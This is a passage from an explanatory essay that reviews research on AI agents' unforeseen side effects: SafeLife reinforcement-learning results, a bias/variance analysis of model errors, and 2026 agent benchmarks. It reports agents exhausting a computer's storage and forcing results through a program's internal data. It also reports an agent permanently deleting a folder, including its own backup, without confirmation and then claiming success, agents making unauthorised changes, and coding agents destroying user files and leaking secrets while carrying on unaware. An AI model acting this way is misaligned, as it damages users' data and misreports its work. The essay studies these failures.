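| PPO | 10 million | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Among the trained SafeLife agents, the one with the lowest side-effect score earned the least reward. More training consistently increased the reward but didn't consistently reduce the damage. A single badly placed cell can destroy a whole pattern in SafeLife, and the random agent did by far the most damage, so incompetence isn't always as harmless as it is in the energy grid example.

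Burden and colleagues also compared each agent's episodes with one another. The PPO agent's side effects were low when it earned almost nothing, rose until it earned about 40% of the maximum reward, and then gradually fell. The researchers suggest that the agent did the most damage when it only partly knew what to do. The robot that could fit through the gap but didn't know about the floor was in a similar position. The low damage at high rewards also has a simpler explanation, which is that many of the most successful episodes were short and had easy solutions, so the agent had less time to disturb anything.

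None of these agents had a perfect reward function, because the reward didn't account for the green patterns. Even an agent that predicted the damage exactly had no reason to avoid it. The experiment therefore shows that skill at a task doesn't automatically make an agent avoid damaging other things, but not how the same agents would have behaved if the reward had included the patterns.

### Whether errors become systematic or erratic

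Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They divide a system's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the system's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a robot should stop at a mark on the floor. If it always stops 10 centimetres past the mark, its squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0. If it stops 10 centimetres short of the mark half the time and 10 centimetres past it the other half, its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

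The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models on tasks that included science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The models usually answered each question at least 30 times. Their errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning, but those questions were also harder. To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

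The effect of a model's size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect future AI systems to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and consider consistent pursuit of a wrong goal less likely.

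Accidents can become less common even as the share of incoherent errors rises. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, half of it from variance, while a large model has an error of 20, with 80% from variance. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, has risen from 50% to 80%, but the amount of error from variance has fallen from 50 to 16. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and they improved fastest on the hardest questions.

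Unforeseen side effects can also be consistent. The robot that doesn't know about the loose board will take the short route every time, so its error is bias, even though its goal is right. One remedy in the paper, averaging several answers to the same question, reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. It wouldn't help here, because a hundred copies of the robot would all choose the short route. The researchers also point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't restore the situation and try again.

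Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the part that comes from a wrong training objective and the part that comes from failing to pursue that objective. A perfect reward function removes the first part. They expect the second part and variance to shrink towards zero in the long run as models become more capable, which would support the view that more capable agents cause fewer unforeseen harms. But their tasks mostly had known answers or tests that determined success, and the models date from 2025, so the results provide little information about novel actions by current agents.

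### Whether language model agents use what they know

Many language models should be able to predict the ordinary consequences of an action, because their training data describes a great many accidents. Several studies from 2026 suggest that agents built on these models often fail to use this information.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) argues that the usual checks look for confirmation that an action is right, and that wrong actions often pass them. Its method, BLACKSWAN, makes the agent look for ways it could be wrong before any action that would change something. The agent predicts the action's intended effect and lists specific reasons why the action might not have that effect. It tests each reason against what it has already seen, or gathers more information without changing anything. It acts only if it refutes every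 reason.

On difficult tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model used its thinking mode, and by 25.2 points when it didn't. The researchers conclude that agents have an underused ability to recognise and correct their own bad actions. This supports the idea that agents could avoid some harm without any new knowledge. But the study measured task success, not harm. An agent can also test only the objections that occur to it, so the robot would have to think of a loose floorboard before it could check for one.

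*SEAM* (2026) tests whether agents notice a danger that becomes visible only when they combine two harmless facts. The dangers are everyday ones, such as allergies, drug interactions and risks to children. For example, an agent might see a guest's allergy on one screen and the ingredients of a meal on another. Each task has a harmless version, which helps to distinguish agents that miss the danger from agents that can't do the task. The paper concludes in its subtitle that agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway".

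Under Google DeepMind's broad definition of knowledge, such a failure might count as misalignment rather than a mistake. The agent may not have cared about the allergy, or it may have cared but never connected the two facts. A perfect reward function would correct the first problem, and better reasoning should correct the second, since the agent already has both facts.

Newer and more capable agents still cause side effects. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a set of long computer tasks, some of which include checks for harmful side effects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made real progress on the tasks but often caused harm along the way. In one case, an agent used up all of a computer's storage to keep its task going, which could have crashed the system. When the agents met obstacles, they also tended to force a result, for instance by extracting a program's internal data instead of using its normal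 interface.

The researchers attribute this to a lack of active concern for the user's safety. The behaviour alone doesn't show that, because even a concerned agent would have acted the same way if it didn't expect the storage to run out. If the agent did expect the storage to run out, a perfect reward function would have stopped it from acting this way.

Irreversible actions are a more direct test of whether agents hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions began with archiving a copy of one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation, and reported success. In another case, a transfer of $5 million failed only because there weren't enough funds. The researchers call this accidental safety and warn against relying on a simulated environment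 to block harmful actions in a test.

The instructions asked for the deletion, so it wasn't an unforeseen effect. If the agent made a mistake, it was about whether the user really meant it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this kind of overreach, which it calls collateral damage, meaning changes that an agent makes during an ordinary task without the user's authorisation. For example, an agent might send a message without knowing which email address the user meant, and an automatic checker might still mark the task as complete. The same instruction could be safe if the contact has one address but risky if there are two. A test therefore has to specify which changes the user authorised as well as what the agent should achieve.

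Part of the argument that more capable agents cause fewer unforeseen harms is that they learn from experience, but an agent can also learn to be less careful. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asked for confirmation before deleting a file of working notes, and the user told it to go ahead without asking. The agent saved a general note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation. In a later test, its task was to cancel what looked like a duplicate appointment. Cancelling would release the slot immediately, and the agent could have compared the two records first. According to the paper's subtitle, agents overgeneralise from such harmless interactions.

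The user's impatience about a file of notes is little evidence of whether the two appointments are the same. A perfect reward function would help by penalizing a lost appointment much more than a moment's annoyance. But the agent would check only if it estimated a real chance that the appointments were different.

The BLACKSWAN results suggest that an agent's caution depends on how people set it up as well as on how much it knows. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), an earlier experiment with agents that could quit, suggests the same.

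None of these agents had a perfect reward function, and the tests rarely distinguish agents that were unaware of a harm from agents that disregarded it. The results are evidence against the idea that an agent capable enough to complete a task will automatically notice its side effects, but they don't refute the stronger claim that an agent with the right motivation would use its abilities better.

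### Damage to real files

Outside the laboratory, users have reported many cases of AI agents damaging their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses a collection of these reports. Agents emptied files, and replaced working code with placeholders and real data with generated data. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords.

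The agents' reactions are the best evidence that mistaken beliefs were involved. Where the report described a reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. An agent that carries on may be unaware of the damage or indifferent to it, but the researchers conclude that neither agents nor users can reliably recognise what an agent's commands do to files. Among users whose awareness is known, most noticed the harm immediately, 10% found out later and 8% never did.

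The damage was often permanent. Where the outcome is known, 23% of cases ended in total data loss and 17% in partial loss. Another 29% took the user considerable effort to repair. Backups make many deletions reversible, so both the user's precautions and the agent's skill affect whether a mistake becomes a trap. However, backups can't undo the leak of a password.

A better reward function would not have helped an agent that believed it was editing the right file. Greater capability might have helped if it had led the agent to check which file it was editing. But the reports include only cases in which something went wrong, so we can't tell from them whether newer agents cause less damage. If a new agent made one-tenth as many mistakes per operation but carried out twenty times as many operations, users would have twice as many accidents to report.
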